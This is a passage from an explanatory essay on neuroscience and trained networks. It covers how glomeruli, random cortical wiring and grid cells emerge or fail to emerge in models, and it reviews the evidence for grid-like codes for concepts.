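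Before training, every sensory neuron carried every receptor type to some degree, and every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer. After training on a million odours, the network classified about 75% of new ones correctly, compared with about 1% by chance. Each sensory neuron now carried essentially one receptor type, and each projection neuron took its input from about ten sensory neurons, all of the same type. The network had formed glomeruli without the task specifying them.

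To measure this, Wang and colleagues defined a GloScore. For one projection neuron, they average the connections from all the sensory neurons of each type, and take the strongest average, *w*₁, and the second strongest, *w*₂. Then

GloScore = (*w*₁ − *w*₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

If the two strongest averages are 0.38 and 0.02, the score is 0.36/0.40, or 0.9, and the neuron receives input almost entirely from one receptor type. If they are 0.20 and 0.18, the score is 0.02/0.38, or about 0.05. The network's score, which is the average over its projection neurons, began near 0 and soon came close to 1.

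The next layer also resembled the fly's. Each Kenyon cell began with input from all 50 projection neurons and ended with strong input from only 3 to 7, compared with about 6 in the fly. The choice of inputs showed no pattern. Pairs of Kenyon cells shared no more inputs than they would with shuffled connections. Wang and colleagues removed very weak connections during training, which makes the inputs easier to count, but they got similar numbers without doing so.

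The researchers had built in 50 projection neurons, exactly one for each receptor type, which might have explained the narrow layer. To check this, they trained a network with a single pool of 2,500 neurons that it could reuse at each processing step. Odours entered through 500 of these neurons. At the second step only about 50 were strongly active, and at the third nearly all were. When the researchers added another step, the network mostly copied the signal along and expanded it one step later. Training therefore seems to produce a narrow layer followed by a wide one even when the sizes of those layers aren't fixed in advance, although this network was a little less accurate, at 67%.

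The comparison with mice is weaker. Experimenters estimate that each neuron at the corresponding stage in a mouse receives roughly 40 to 100 inputs. Wang and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of receptor types, *N*, and found that the number of inputs, *K*, grew as about 0.37*N*^0.82. For a mouse's thousand or so types, this gives 106, which is close. But when they trained networks to keep learning new classes, as animals do, *K* grew as 2.84*N*^0.12, which gives only about 7. They have no theory of why the 0.82 power law holds, and they caution that they tried only one way of adding continued learning.

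### Why the connections have to be positive

Wang and colleagues had at first allowed no negative connections between the receptors and the Kenyon cells, because in the animals these stages excite the neurons that follow them. The paper's most informative result came from lifting this restriction on the input to the projection neurons. The GloScore fell, and each projection neuron now received a dense mixture of positive and negative signals from many receptor types, yet the network classified odours as accurately as before.

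Their explanation is that Kenyon cells separate odours best when the signals reaching them are uncorrelated. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the activities of two receptor types that vary independently, each with variance *V*. Suppose one projection neuron computes *ar*₁ + *br*₂ and another computes *cr*₁ + *dr*₂. The covariance of the two outputs, a measure of how much they rise and fall together, is (*ac* + *bd*)*V*.

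If connections can be negative, this covariance can be zero even when both neurons mix both receptors. For example, the covariance of *r*₁ + *r*₂ and *r*₁ − *r*₂ is (1 − 1)*V* = 0. If no connection can be negative, *ac* and *bd* cannot cancel, so the covariance is zero only if both are zero. Each receptor type can then feed only one of the two projection neurons. With 50 receptor types and 50 projection neurons that all need some input, each neuron must have a type to itself, which is the arrangement found in an animal's glomeruli.

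The original activities and their sum and difference contain the same information, just as the two lists of town coordinates do. Restricting connections to positive values changes only the format of that information, which is why the network remains accurate without the restriction.

This explanation is incomplete, because the theory that favours uncorrelated signals applies to networks that keep learning new classes, and the main experiment used a fixed set of classes. The glomeruli also formed when the researchers correlated the activities of different receptor types, so that no arrangement of positive connections could have removed the correlation completely. Mixing the receptor types would have increased the correlation, however, which fits the general idea. The older conjecture that glomeruli exist mainly to average out noise does not explain the result, because the model's sensory neurons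 had no noise by default.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the likeness between flies and mice reflects "an underlying logic rather than shared developmental principles". Their experiments support this if the logic includes the restriction to excitatory connections. Glomeruli are a good solution for a system that classifies odours using only excitatory connections. Most artificial networks can also use negative ones, so an artificial nose could match a mouse's without glomeruli. Finding glomeruli in two systems is therefore some evidence that they face the same restriction, but very little evidence that they sort odours into the same kinds.

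### Separate pathways for identity and innate valence

A fly can learn that an odour predicts sugar, but it also approaches or avoids some odours it has never encountered. The learned responses depend on the Kenyon cells and the innate ones on another region, the lateral horn. Wang and colleagues trained a network to output each odour's class and its valence (attractive, aversive or neutral) to test whether the same division would appear.

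The researchers supplied the valence labels. They chose five of the 50 receptor types to signal attractive odours and five to signal aversive ones. An attractive or aversive odour activated its special receptor about three times as strongly as the others. 80% of odours were neutral, so a network could have scored 80% on valence by classifying every odour as neutral.

The third layer began as a uniform population of 2,500 neurons and split into two groups. About 2,000 neurons behaved like Kenyon cells, taking input from five to seven projection neurons in no particular pattern and connecting strongly to the class outputs. Another 50 to 200 behaved like lateral horn neurons, typically taking one strong input and connecting mainly to the valence outputs. Disabling the first group made the network much worse at identifying odours, but it could still judge valence. Disabling the second group had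 the opposite effect. This describes the networks that divided most naturally into two groups. Some of the 24 networks the researchers trained divided better into three.

The network developed an efficient way to route two kinds of answer, one based on a single strong signal and the other on a combination of many. The training labels determined which odours counted as good. If the researchers had swapped the attractive and aversive labels, the same two pathways should have formed with opposite outputs. The separation also depended on receptors that responded especially strongly to attractive and aversive odours, since no innate pathway appeared without them.

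### What a glomerulus summarises

A glomerulus is in one respect an excellent example of an abstraction. Among the sensory neurons in a mouse's nose that carry one type of receptor, each neuron's activity reflects how strongly the air is stimulating that receptor, plus some random fluctuation of its own. The neurons are therefore independent given the strength of the stimulation, and any large group of them is enough to estimate that strength accurately. So the strength of the stimulation meets the two conditions for a natural latent, at least approximately.

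The glomerulus recovers this number by pooling signals from redundant neurons. According to *Bio-Inspired Strategies for Improving the Selectivity and Sensitivity of Artificial Noses*, a review of electronic noses, the next cells send an averaged signal to the cortex. Averaging keeps what the neurons' signals have in common and reduces their fluctuations. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging ten neurons reduces their typical size to 1/√10, or about 32%, of a single neuron's, and averaging a thousand reduces it to about 3%.

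But what they share is a receptor. The number describes how the current mixture of molecules acts on one kind of protein, and that effect rarely corresponds to one kind of object. *Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons in the mouse* notes that receptors respond to a broad range of molecules and that a single odorant typically activates several of them. A banana and a tin of paint might activate the same glomerulus. The brain has to combine the activity of many glomeruli at a later stage before it has anything like the smell of a banana.

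Different receptors would also give different summaries of an odour. People have about 400 types of working receptor, and according to *Cortical field maps across human sensory cortex* the genes for them vary by about 30% between individuals. A fly's receptors are unrelated to a mouse's. Two animals can therefore have equally orderly glomeruli that separate odours differently.

The best counterexamples are the few receptors that respond specifically to an odour with a fixed meaning, such as a pheromone. A glomerulus for one of these does come close to a category in the animal's world, but that is because natural selection has tuned the receptor to an odour that matters to the animal. Pooling signals from identical sensors would still produce a glomerulus if the receptor responded to an arbitrary assortment of molecules.

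The artificial network is an extreme case of this. Its odours were random numbers and its classes were random pairs of prototypes, so it had no natural categories to find, yet it developed glomeruli. Glomeruli in real animals can therefore hardly show that those animals have found natural kinds of smell.

### Similarity after random wiring

The orderly arrangement ends beyond the glomeruli. In mice, the signals go to the piriform cortex, where each neuron receives input from an apparently random collection of glomeruli. The fly's Kenyon cells receive their input in much the same way. *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* proposes that the disorder is useful because it lets an animal learn to attach a meaning to an odour using almost any small group of neurons. If that is right, flies and mammals have converged on a layer that commits them to very few categories in advance.

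The neuroscientist Evan Schaffer told the Simons Foundation (2020) that critics had long rejected random connectivity "because then you couldn't generalize". To apply the concept of citrus fruit to both lemons and limes, a brain has to respond to them in similar ways, and random connections would seem to scramble that similarity.

A small example shows why similarity between odours can survive random wiring. Suppose lemon, lime and petrol each activate ten glomeruli, and lemon shares eight of its ten with lime and two with petrol. If each cortical neuron takes input from one glomerulus at random, 80% of the neurons that respond to lemon also respond to lime, and 20% also respond to petrol. If each neuron instead takes input from two glomeruli at random and fires only when both are active, those shares become (8 × 7)/(10 × 9), or about 62%, for lime and (2 × 1)/(10 × 9), or about 2%, for petrol.

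The second arrangement makes all the odours easier to tell apart, but lime is still far closer to lemon than petrol is. If there are plenty of neurons, a different random wiring would change which of them respond to both fruits but hardly change how many do.

Schaffer, Stettler and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Odor Perception on the Two Sides of the Brain* by imaging neurons in living brains and building a mathematical model. They found that correlations between odours carry over from the olfactory bulb, where the glomeruli are, to the piriform cortex. Because the wiring is random, a given odour activates different neurons in different individuals, and even in the two halves of one brain. In the model, these different representations could still produce agreement about odour quality. According to the paper, telling odours apart takes far fewer neurons than the piriform cortex contains,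 but consistent generalisation may take all of them.

The two brains share a pattern of similarities between odours, even though their neurons don't match one by one. This weakens the idea that minds need closely matching circuits to group things alike. The two brains still have a lot in common, though, because their glomeruli deliver similar patterns to begin with.

Random wiring does not fully explain how the cortex represents odours, however. Pashkovski, Iurilli and colleagues (2020), in *Structure and flexibility in cortical representations of odor space*, recorded from the piriform cortex of mice and from the fibres that bring it signals from the bulb. One of their sets of 22 odours varied systematically in the length of the molecule's carbon chain and in its chemical family. When they fed the recorded bulb signals through a simulation of random wiring, the similarities between odours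 survived, as Schaffer and colleagues would expect. The real cortex also kept many of the similarities, but it grouped related odours more tightly than the simulation did and changed some of the relationships. The signals from the bulb arranged odours mostly by chain length, while the deeper layer of cortex arranged them mostly by chemical family.

The changes come from connections among the cortical neurons. When Pashkovski and colleagues used a toxin to block those connections, the relationships between odours became more like those in the bulb again. Experience can also alter these relationships. After the researchers repeatedly exposed mice to a mixture of two chemical families, with no reward or training, the cortex responded to the two families more similarly. Responses to pairs of odours that had not been in the mixture did not become more similar.

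Experience may also coordinate the two sides of the brain. *Bilateral Alignment of Receptive Fields in the Olfactory Cortex* reports that single neurons in the mouse cortex respond similarly to an odour whichever nostril it enters. The study finds that purely random connections cannot explain this similarity, but that it is easy to explain if connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.

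A grouping such as "citrus" therefore seems to depend more on learning in the cortex than on the glomeruli. Natural sources tend to give off related chemicals together, so a brain that links odours which occur together will tend to group the products of one source. This could plausibly lead different animals towards the same categories. It would work just as well in an animal without glomeruli, as long as the animal could detect the relevant chemicals and encountered them in the same combinations.

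Pashkovski and colleagues found that the arrangement of odours was similar across mice. They could identify an odour in one mouse from its distances to other odours, as measured in other mice. They tested each set of odours on only three mice, all with much the same receptors, so this is good evidence about mice but little evidence about minds in general. The deeper cortical layer also matched the animals' behaviour better than the bulb did, as measured by how much a mouse that had grown used to one odour lost interest in another.

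Pashkovski and colleagues point out that even a perfectly shared arrangement of odours might explain why lemon smells like orange, but not why lemon smells like lemon. The distances between odours determine the map's shape, but not what each point on it stands for. The researchers suggest that brains might anchor the map with a few fixed points, perhaps from receptors with innate meanings or from experiences that nearly every animal has, such as the smell of its mother's milk. In the Kavli Foundation's *A Rose is a Rose is a Rose*, Schaffer similarly suggests that "a little bit of common experience" is enough for two people to agree on what they are smelling.

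## Grid cells and attractor networks

Edge detectors and glomeruli respond to current sensory input. A rat crossing a dark barn, by contrast, has to store its heading and position and update both from its own movements. Rats and bats have grid cells, which fire at locations that form a hexagonal lattice, and some trained networks have units with the same unusual pattern. Researchers disagree about how much the task of navigation explains it.

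### How a ring holds a heading and moves it

A ring attractor stores a heading as a bump of activity. The usual equation for the activity *rᵢ* of neuron *i* in the ring is

d*rᵢ*/d*t* = −*rᵢ* + *f*(Σⱼ *W*(*i* − *j*) *rⱼ*)

*W*(*i* − *j*) is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and *f* turns the total input into a firing rate. The term −*rᵢ* makes activity fade without input. The bump lasts because the neurons inside it excite one another and inhibit the rest.

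The strength *W* depends only on how far apart two neurons are around the ring. Every neuron therefore has the same connections as its neighbour, shifted by one place, so if a bump at north is stable, a bump at north-east is equally stable. This lets the ring store any heading, but it also means that nothing pushes the bump back when noise moves it along the ring, so errors build up until the animal sees a landmark.

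Two more sets of neurons move the bump, and each of these neurons responds to a combination of heading and turn direction. Suppose the ring has eight neurons, 45° apart. The neuron for north excites two partners. One is most active during left turns and connects back to the ring neuron for north-west, and the other is most active during right turns and connects back to the one for north-east. While the animal holds still, both partners are equally active and the bump stays put. During a left turn, the first partner is more active and the bump moves to north-west, where the next pair of partners continues the process. A faster turn increases the difference in activity and moves the bump faster, so the bump's position reflects the sum of all the turns.

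Theorists proposed these shifted connections in the 1990s. Experimenters later found such a circuit in the fruit fly, according to Dorrell and Whittington's *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about why grid cells exist.

### From a ring to a lattice

An animal's heading returns to its starting value after a full turn, but its position on a floor can keep changing indefinitely, and a fixed number of neurons has to represent it. One solution is a code that repeats. We can picture the neurons on a square sheet with one bump of activity. If the left edge connects to the right edge and the top to the bottom, a bump that leaves on one side comes back on the other. A sheet joined like this is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. As the animal walks in a straight line, the bump keeps circling the torus, and each neuron fires again at regular intervals.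 Over the whole floor, the places where one neuron fires form a lattice.

Some theorists had suggested a repeating code before anyone recorded a grid cell, though they expected a square lattice. A hexagonal lattice can arise on a large sheet of neurons where each neuron excites its close neighbours and suppresses those a little further off. Activity breaks up into many separate bumps, which form a hexagonal arrangement because they pack like coins pushed together on a table. The animal's movement shifts the whole pattern across the sheet.

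A rodent's grid cells are grouped into only a handful of modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and nearly the same orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Other nearby neurons fire on the same lattice but only for one direction of travel, as the ring's partner neurons would. Dorrell and Whittington cite estimates, based on spike timing, of the connections between the two kinds of cell. These estimates match the shifted pattern.

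Recordings also support the torus. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports that when mice ran in place on a wheel, their grid-cell activity still moved across the torus, mostly in one direction, as it would on a walk. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* reports that grid cells track movement accurately when animals navigate by path integration, although the cells switch between reference frames.

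### One rule for every place

Let *g*(*x*) be the list of all the cells' activities when the animal is at position *x*. To path-integrate, the animal has to get the next list from the present one and the step it has just taken. A strict version of this condition is

*g*(*x* + Δ*x*) = *W*(Δ*x*) *g*(*x*)

where Δ*x* is the step and *W*(Δ*x*) is a matrix, here a table of connection strengths for that step. The table depends on the step and not on *x*, so "one metre north" changes the activity by the same rule everywhere, including places the animal has never visited. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, use a looser version in which any recurrent network, one that feeds its activity back into itself, can compute the next list.

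Waves satisfy the strict condition. Suppose that along a corridor one cell's activity is cos(*kx*) and another's is sin(*kx*), where *k* sets how often they repeat. After a step, the first cell's activity should be

cos(*k*(*x* + Δ*x*)) = cos(*k*Δ*x*) cos(*kx*) − sin(*k*Δ*x*) sin(*kx*)

This is a weighted sum of the two old activities, with weights that depend only on the step. The second cell works the same way. A smooth code that satisfies the condition with a fixed number of cells and bounded activity can contain only a limited number of waves, so repeating patterns are a natural result.

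But a code can satisfy the condition without waves. For example, one cell's activity could be the position in metres and another's could always be 1. The new position is then 1 times the first activity plus Δ*x* times the second, so the weights again depend only on the step. In a brain, the first cell would have to fire faster and faster as the animal walked on, whereas a computer can easily store a large number. So path integration leads to a repeating code only when something limits how active each unit can be.

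### Twelve cells for sixty positions

A small example shows what an animal gains from several modules. A corridor is marked in steps from 0 to 59, and the animal has three modules, with 3, 4 and 5 cells. In the first module, one cell fires at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, the next at 1, 4, 7, and the last at 2, 5, 8. Cells in the other two modules fire with periods of 4 and 5. At any position, exactly one cell in each module is active. If the cells in each module are numbered from 0, the active cell's number is the remainder when the position is divided by the module's period.

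At position 17 the remainders are 2, 1 and 2. Because 3, 4 and 5 have no common factors, no other position from 0 to 59 has the same three remainders. Twelve cells can therefore label 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 positions, whereas a code with one cell per position would need 60.

One step forward moves every module by one cell. Going from 17 to 18 changes the remainders from 2, 1, 2 to 0, 2, 3, with the first module wrapping round to its start. Seven steps move the modules by 1, 3 and 2 cells, from any starting point. The full table *W*(Δ*x*) consists of three small shifts that operate separately.

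Twelve cells could in principle label 4,096 (2¹²) positions instead of 60, if every combination of active and silent cells stood for a different place. However, each combination would then need its own rule for a step forward, and an animal would have to learn the rules place by place. With modules, the cells label far fewer positions, but the same update rule works at all of them.

They have other drawbacks too. If the first module slips by one cell at position 17, the remainders become 0, 1 and 2, which stand for position 57, at the far end of the corridor. The code is also harder to read. The activity of the three cells that represent position 17 adds up to 3 there, but it still adds up to 2 at position 37, where two of them are active. To recognise only position 17, a later neuron has to respond only when all three are active, which a plain weighted sum cannot do. How the rest of the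 system uses the code turned out to be central to the argument about trained networks.

### Lattices in trained networks

In 2018 Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to compute position in a two-dimensional arena from velocity. Some units became active in grid-like patterns, and others responded to the arena's borders or in parallel bands, though nobody had built in these responses. The grid-like patterns were often square, however, while those of biological grid cells are hexagonal.

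Banino and colleagues published a larger model in *Nature* in the same year, the one Quanta Magazine reported on. They wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Their units' firing maps looked more hexagonal but were very uneven. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) later measured how well these maps matched a hexagonal pattern, and the scores were no higher than those of smoothed random noise (*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*). Banino's network also lost track of the simulated animal's position when the animal walked beyond the training arena.

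Sorscher and colleagues wanted to explain why networks sometimes develop square lattices, sometimes hexagonal ones and sometimes a mess. Their networks had to report position through simulated place cells. Real place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire at one or several places. The choice of output, or readout, made a large difference:

- With broad, simple bumps as the place cells, the networks developed square lattices.
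- When each simulated place cell had a ring of suppression around its bump, the networks developed irregular blotches.
- When the researchers kept that ring and also prevented the internal units from having negative activity, regular hexagonal lattices appeared.

The same thing happened in three quite different networks, including one that did no path integration at all.

Their theory treats the internal units as building blocks for the place cells. The best building blocks are waves, as in the corridor example, and the ring of suppression makes waves of one particular length the most useful. Waves of that length can run in any direction, so many mixtures of them would work equally well if activity could be negative. Ruling out negative activity favours a hexagonal pattern, which gives more contrast for less activity than a square one. Adding two waves at right angles gives a square pattern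 that ranges from 2 to −2. It needs a constant 2 added to keep every value at or above zero, and its peaks are then twice its average activity. Adding three waves at 120° to each other gives a hexagonal pattern that ranges from 3 to −1.5, so it needs only 1.5 added, and its peaks are then three times its average.

### Eleven thousand networks

If the theory is right about readouts, it is unclear how much path integration contributes to the emergence of grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the network type, units, training method and readout. A network passed the navigation test if its average error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a high enough hexagonal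 score.

The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had a grid-like unit. Even 10% overstates how readily grid cells appear, because Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated their search on settings that earlier papers had used to produce them.

Networks did not develop lattices when they output position as ordinary coordinates, as a distance and an angle, or through simple bell-shaped place cells. Lattices appeared only with a readout called the "difference of softmaxes", which subtracts a broad bump from a narrow one after scaling each so that its total over all the place cells is 1. A similar readout without that scaling rarely produced them. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks with this unscaled readout, using settings for which the theory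 predicted lattices, and only one scored higher than networks with the specially tuned softmax readout. Two others with the same settings but different random starting points did not.

The readout also determined the spacing of the lattice. Wider bumps produced wider spacing, so the programmers had chosen the spacing and it could not count as a prediction about brains. Almost every network had only one module, whereas a rodent has several. Real place cells have no ring of suppression around them, and many fire at more than one place. Making the simulated place cells more realistic in these ways eliminated the lattices, but the networks still navigated well.

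Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who was not involved in the work, told the McGovern Institute that reproducing a known result is not very surprising because networks have so many adjustable parameters. He thinks a network is more useful when it predicts something nobody has measured yet. Adjusting a network until grid cells appear is much like publishing only the successful comparisons.

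The two groups then argued about what the earlier work had claimed. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new results agreed with their theory, because grid cells appeared when the theory predicted they would and were missing when it predicted they would not.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that this conceded their main point. They argued that the theory describes the readout and would predict lattices even in a network that received no information about movement. They also disputed the theory's accuracy. Networks with non-negative units developed square lattices as well as hexagonal ones. The earlier reply had found lattices robust for bumps 11 to 13 centimetres wide, but across a range of 8 to 20 centimetres,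 small changes in width could make the lattices vanish.

Both sides accept that whether these networks develop a lattice depends largely on the readout, and Schaeffer and colleagues are right that "networks trained to path-integrate develop grid cells" is a misleading summary. Their experiments show less about real grid cells, because they count a network as having grid cells if even one unit has a lattice, which ignores how the units fit together. Path integration seems to matter most for the arrangement of whole modules.

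### What path integration explains

Dorrell and Whittington compare theories that require only an accurate code for position with theories that also require path integration. Both can produce hexagonal lattices, but without path integration the lattices of different cells tend to fall into two groups rotated 30° from each other. In animals, the lattices of cells in the same module line up, and adding path integration to the theory reproduces this alignment.

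The corridor example suggests why. If the cells in a module are shifted copies of one another, a given step always moves activity from a given cell to the same next cell. If some lattices are rotated, the right next cell also depends on where the animal is. Alignment is a drawback for a code that only has to label places, because two places that evoke the same response in one cell of a module evoke the same response in all of them. Rotated lattices would help distinguish those places.

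Later models also managed without the disputed readout. Xu and colleagues require the network's activity to change by the same amount for a short step in any direction:

‖*v*(*x* + Δ*x*) − *v*(*x*)‖ ≈ *s*‖Δ*x*‖

Here *v*(*x*) is the list of activities, the double bars denote length and *s* is a constant. With this constraint, hexagonal lattices appeared in several kinds of recurrent network whose place cells had plain bell-shaped responses. In *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025), a model that only encoded position formed hexagons only when its size and capacity were explicitly penalized. When the same model had to path-integrate, it formed them without those penalties.

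Dorrell and Whittington's verdict is that grid cells are the most efficient code for position that also supports path integration, given biological limits such as low firing rates that cannot be negative. Which code comes out best in their comparison depends on the task, the readout and the number of neurons:

| Neurons and readout | Position only | Position and path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Few neurons, weighted-sum readout | Place cells with one field each | One module of grid cells |
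| Few neurons, non-linear readout | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |
| More neurons than positions to tell apart | Place cells | Place cells |

A non-linear readout can recognise position 17 from the combined activity of three cells. When an animal has plenty of neurons, it has no reason to use each one for many places, and the simplest code is best.

The review's experimental case is weaker than its theoretical one. In one experiment, researchers removed a type of receptor from the region of the mouse brain that includes the grid cells. The grid cells' firing deteriorated while other location-sensitive neurons kept working, and the mice became worse at path integration. Peer reviewers pointed out that this result could have other explanations, and that grid cells within a module vary slightly in spacing and orientation. Dorrell and Whittington agreed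 to tone down their account of the experiments, though they still think the evidence as a whole favours path integration.

They are less worried than Schaeffer and colleagues about models that work only with particular settings, since a brain could simply have those settings. That is a fair defence of a model of the rat brain, but it gives much less support to the inference that unfamiliar minds will develop grid cells, because those minds may have different settings.

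### Grid cells that the network does not need

Even when a trained network has convincing grid cells, it may not use them to navigate. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* by removing units from a trained network. The network could still path-integrate without the units that had high hexagonal scores. The crucial units responded in parallel bands.

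Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, traced how information flowed through such a network and found that velocity signals went first to the band cells. In Dorrell and Whittington's account of the result, the network splits the two-dimensional problem into one-dimensional ones. Two sets of band cells form ring attractors, each tracking movement along a different direction. The grid cells combine the bands, largely because the training objective rewards lattices. Chu and colleagues think the grid cells do somewhat more, coordinating with the band cells, but they also reject the idea that grid cells are the main integrator.

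In the attractor model that best fits the rodent data, grid cells and their direction-sensitive partners perform path integration themselves. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that brains and standard trained networks probably path-integrate by fundamentally different mechanisms, and they know of no trained network that has reproduced the mechanism with partner cells. Two units can therefore have the same hexagonal firing map even if one is essential to navigation and the other contributes almost nothing to it. Disabling the units would reveal this difference.

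A network can also navigate without grid cells. The network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* path-integrates using other location-sensitive units. The paper presents this only as evidence that the task can be done without grid cells, not that real grid cells play no part in path integration.

### Grid cells without a target to copy

A model from May 2026 avoids the main complaint about the earlier networks, because its training target contains neither positions nor place cells. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network of 2,048 units to predict what a simulated animal would sense next. Half the units received incomplete, noisy sensations together with the animal's speed and turns. The other half received signals only from within the network. (This is a different group from the one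 that trained a network to classify odours.)

The network also had to obey Dale's law, the rule that each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Wang and colleagues made 80% of the units excitatory and 20% inhibitory. After training, the network had 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones. Most of the grid-like units were in the half of the network that received no outside input. The place-like units appeared first, as place cells do in young rats.

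When the researchers removed Dale's law and retrained the network, the number of grid-like units among those with no outside input fell from 58 to 3. The others had irregular stripes or several scattered peaks. When they kept the law but let the network learn a constant offset for each unit, which can quieten units without inhibition, no units passed the test for grid cells. Removing the information about movement did not eliminate grid cells, probably because the network could infer movement from changes in its sensory input.

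Differences in random starting points could produce a drop as large as the one from 58 to 3. Across ten networks that all obeyed Dale's law and differed in their starting points, the average was 30.0 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19.2. That puts 58 about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and 3 about 1.4 below it. Wang and colleagues' network also had only one module, and they counted a unit as grid-like if its hexagonal score was above 0.3, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues used 0.8.

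Still, the result resembles the one for glomeruli, where a network that could use negative connections classified odours equally well without sorting its inputs by receptor. In both cases, a biological restriction on the signs of connections seems to help produce the structure that looks distinctive.

### Shared positions, different formats

Two of Schaeffer's networks might both represent the agent's position to within 10 centimetres, one with a hexagonal lattice and one without. Position is the content they share, and the lattice is only one format for it. In those experiments, most networks learned position, but only about a tenth of those had even one grid-like unit.

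A missing lattice is weak evidence that a network lacks a representation of position. Suppose a network has a 0.5 probability of tracking its position, and lattices appear in 10% of networks that do and in none that do not. Failing to find a lattice lowers the probability only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 0.47.

The agreement on position is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers trained those networks to report position. Wang and colleagues' network is better evidence that a system can learn to represent position without being trained to report it. It was trained only to predict sensations, and all ten versions developed close to 300 place-like units, with a standard deviation of 4.9. But the researchers had generated the sensations so that they were similar in nearby places, and the animal's location and movement were nearly all there was to learn. A system that has to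 predict what it will sense in a street or a kitchen can summarize its input in many more ways.

Position is also unusually convenient to represent. It varies smoothly, and a step changes it in the same way everywhere, so a single *W*(Δ*x*) can work. No one has written down the equivalent of a step for "promise" or "agent", although some neuroscientists think that brains reuse grid cells for more abstract spaces.

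If Dorrell and Whittington are right about resources, large AI systems have less need than a rat to develop grid cells. A rat has to track its position with tens of thousands of them. A machine with enough units could use a separate one for each place and represent its position just as well.

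## Whether navigation circuits also organise concepts

If the brain reuses its spatial code for abstract knowledge, a person's grid cells should respond to a range of ideas much as a rat's respond to the floor it crosses. Two systems that had both developed grid cells for navigation would then also organise their knowledge in partly similar ways. To test for reuse, researchers need a set of ideas with clear distances and directions between them.

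### A map of birds

In *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016) used pictures of birds that differed only in neck and leg length. Each bird is a point on a plane, with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other. If a bird's neck grows while its legs stay the same, the bird moves at 0°. If both grow at the same rate, it moves at 45°.

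According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *how the brain makes sense with mental maps* (2016), 28 people trained for several hours on a computer game in which they reshaped the birds and had to learn which Christmas symbols went with certain shapes. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, a later paper about speech sounds, describes the task in the scanner. Participants watched a bird change shape for one second and imagined the same change continuing for another four. They then chose the symbol that the bird would have reached. This is much like path integration, except that participants tracked changes in the bird's neck and legs instead of movement across a floor.

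The scanner signal rose and fell six times as the direction of change went round a full circle. Other researchers had already found this six-fold pattern in people moving through virtual rooms. In the bird task it appeared in several regions, including the entorhinal cortex (where rodents have grid cells) and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low behind the forehead).

### Why a scanner cannot show the lattice

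Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons, in blocks of tissue a few millimetres across. Each block contains far too many neurons to tell apart. The lattices of the grid cells in a block are shifted relative to one another, so wherever the person is, some cells are active and others are silent. Their total activity is nearly the same everywhere, so the measurement doesn't show the lattice.

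The lattices do share an orientation, however, so the direction of movement might affect the total. Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, simulated 1,024 grid cells to compare three explanations of how it could:

- Some grid cells also respond to the direction of travel, and prefer directions that run along the lattice.
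- Movement along the lattice passes through the firing fields of fewer cells more often, so those cells tire.
- Neighbouring cells have similar lattices with similar shifts, so their activity does not average out within a block.

The first explanation did best and worked for every kind of path. There is too little data on real cells to judge the second, and the simulations did not clearly support the third. But the first is hard to apply to the bird experiment, because it relies on cells that respond to the direction of the head. A person imagining a bird with a longer neck isn't facing in any direction on the plane of birds. For the explanation to apply there, the brain would also need cells that respond to the direction in which a bird is changing.

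Researchers test for the signal by comparing different parts of the data. Let *φ* be the direction of movement. From one part they estimate the angle *φ*₀ at which the signal is strongest, and in the other they check whether the signal follows

cos[6(*φ* − *φ*₀)]

If *φ*₀ is 10°, the signal should be strongest at 10°, 70° and every 60° after that, and weakest halfway between, at 40°, 100° and so on. Random noise will also produce a best angle in the first part of the data, but there is no reason for that angle to fit the second part.

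The safeguard matters because the first map of the bird signal was probably biased towards finding a signal, as Constantinescu (2016) notes in *Identifying hexagonally symmetric signals across the whole brain*. The team used the map only to choose regions for further tests of whether the angles from separate scans agreed. In one test, described in *Grid angle consistency between separate sessions acquired within the same day* (2016), the prefrontal angle from one session predicted the signal in another session less than half an hour away.

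### Replications, failures and single neurons

The best replication, *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation*, uses invented objects called Greebles, which have two adjustable parts. The 33 participants changed the lengths of both parts until each Greeble matched a target, without knowing that the researchers had arranged the objects on a plane. The signal in the right entorhinal cortex had six peaks, and tests for three, four, five or seven peaks found no effect there. The effect size was 0.62 standard deviations, which is probably too high because the researchers measured it in the same patch of tissue where they had found the effect. They also found a three-fold pattern in the hippocampus, which nobody had reported before, even for physical space.

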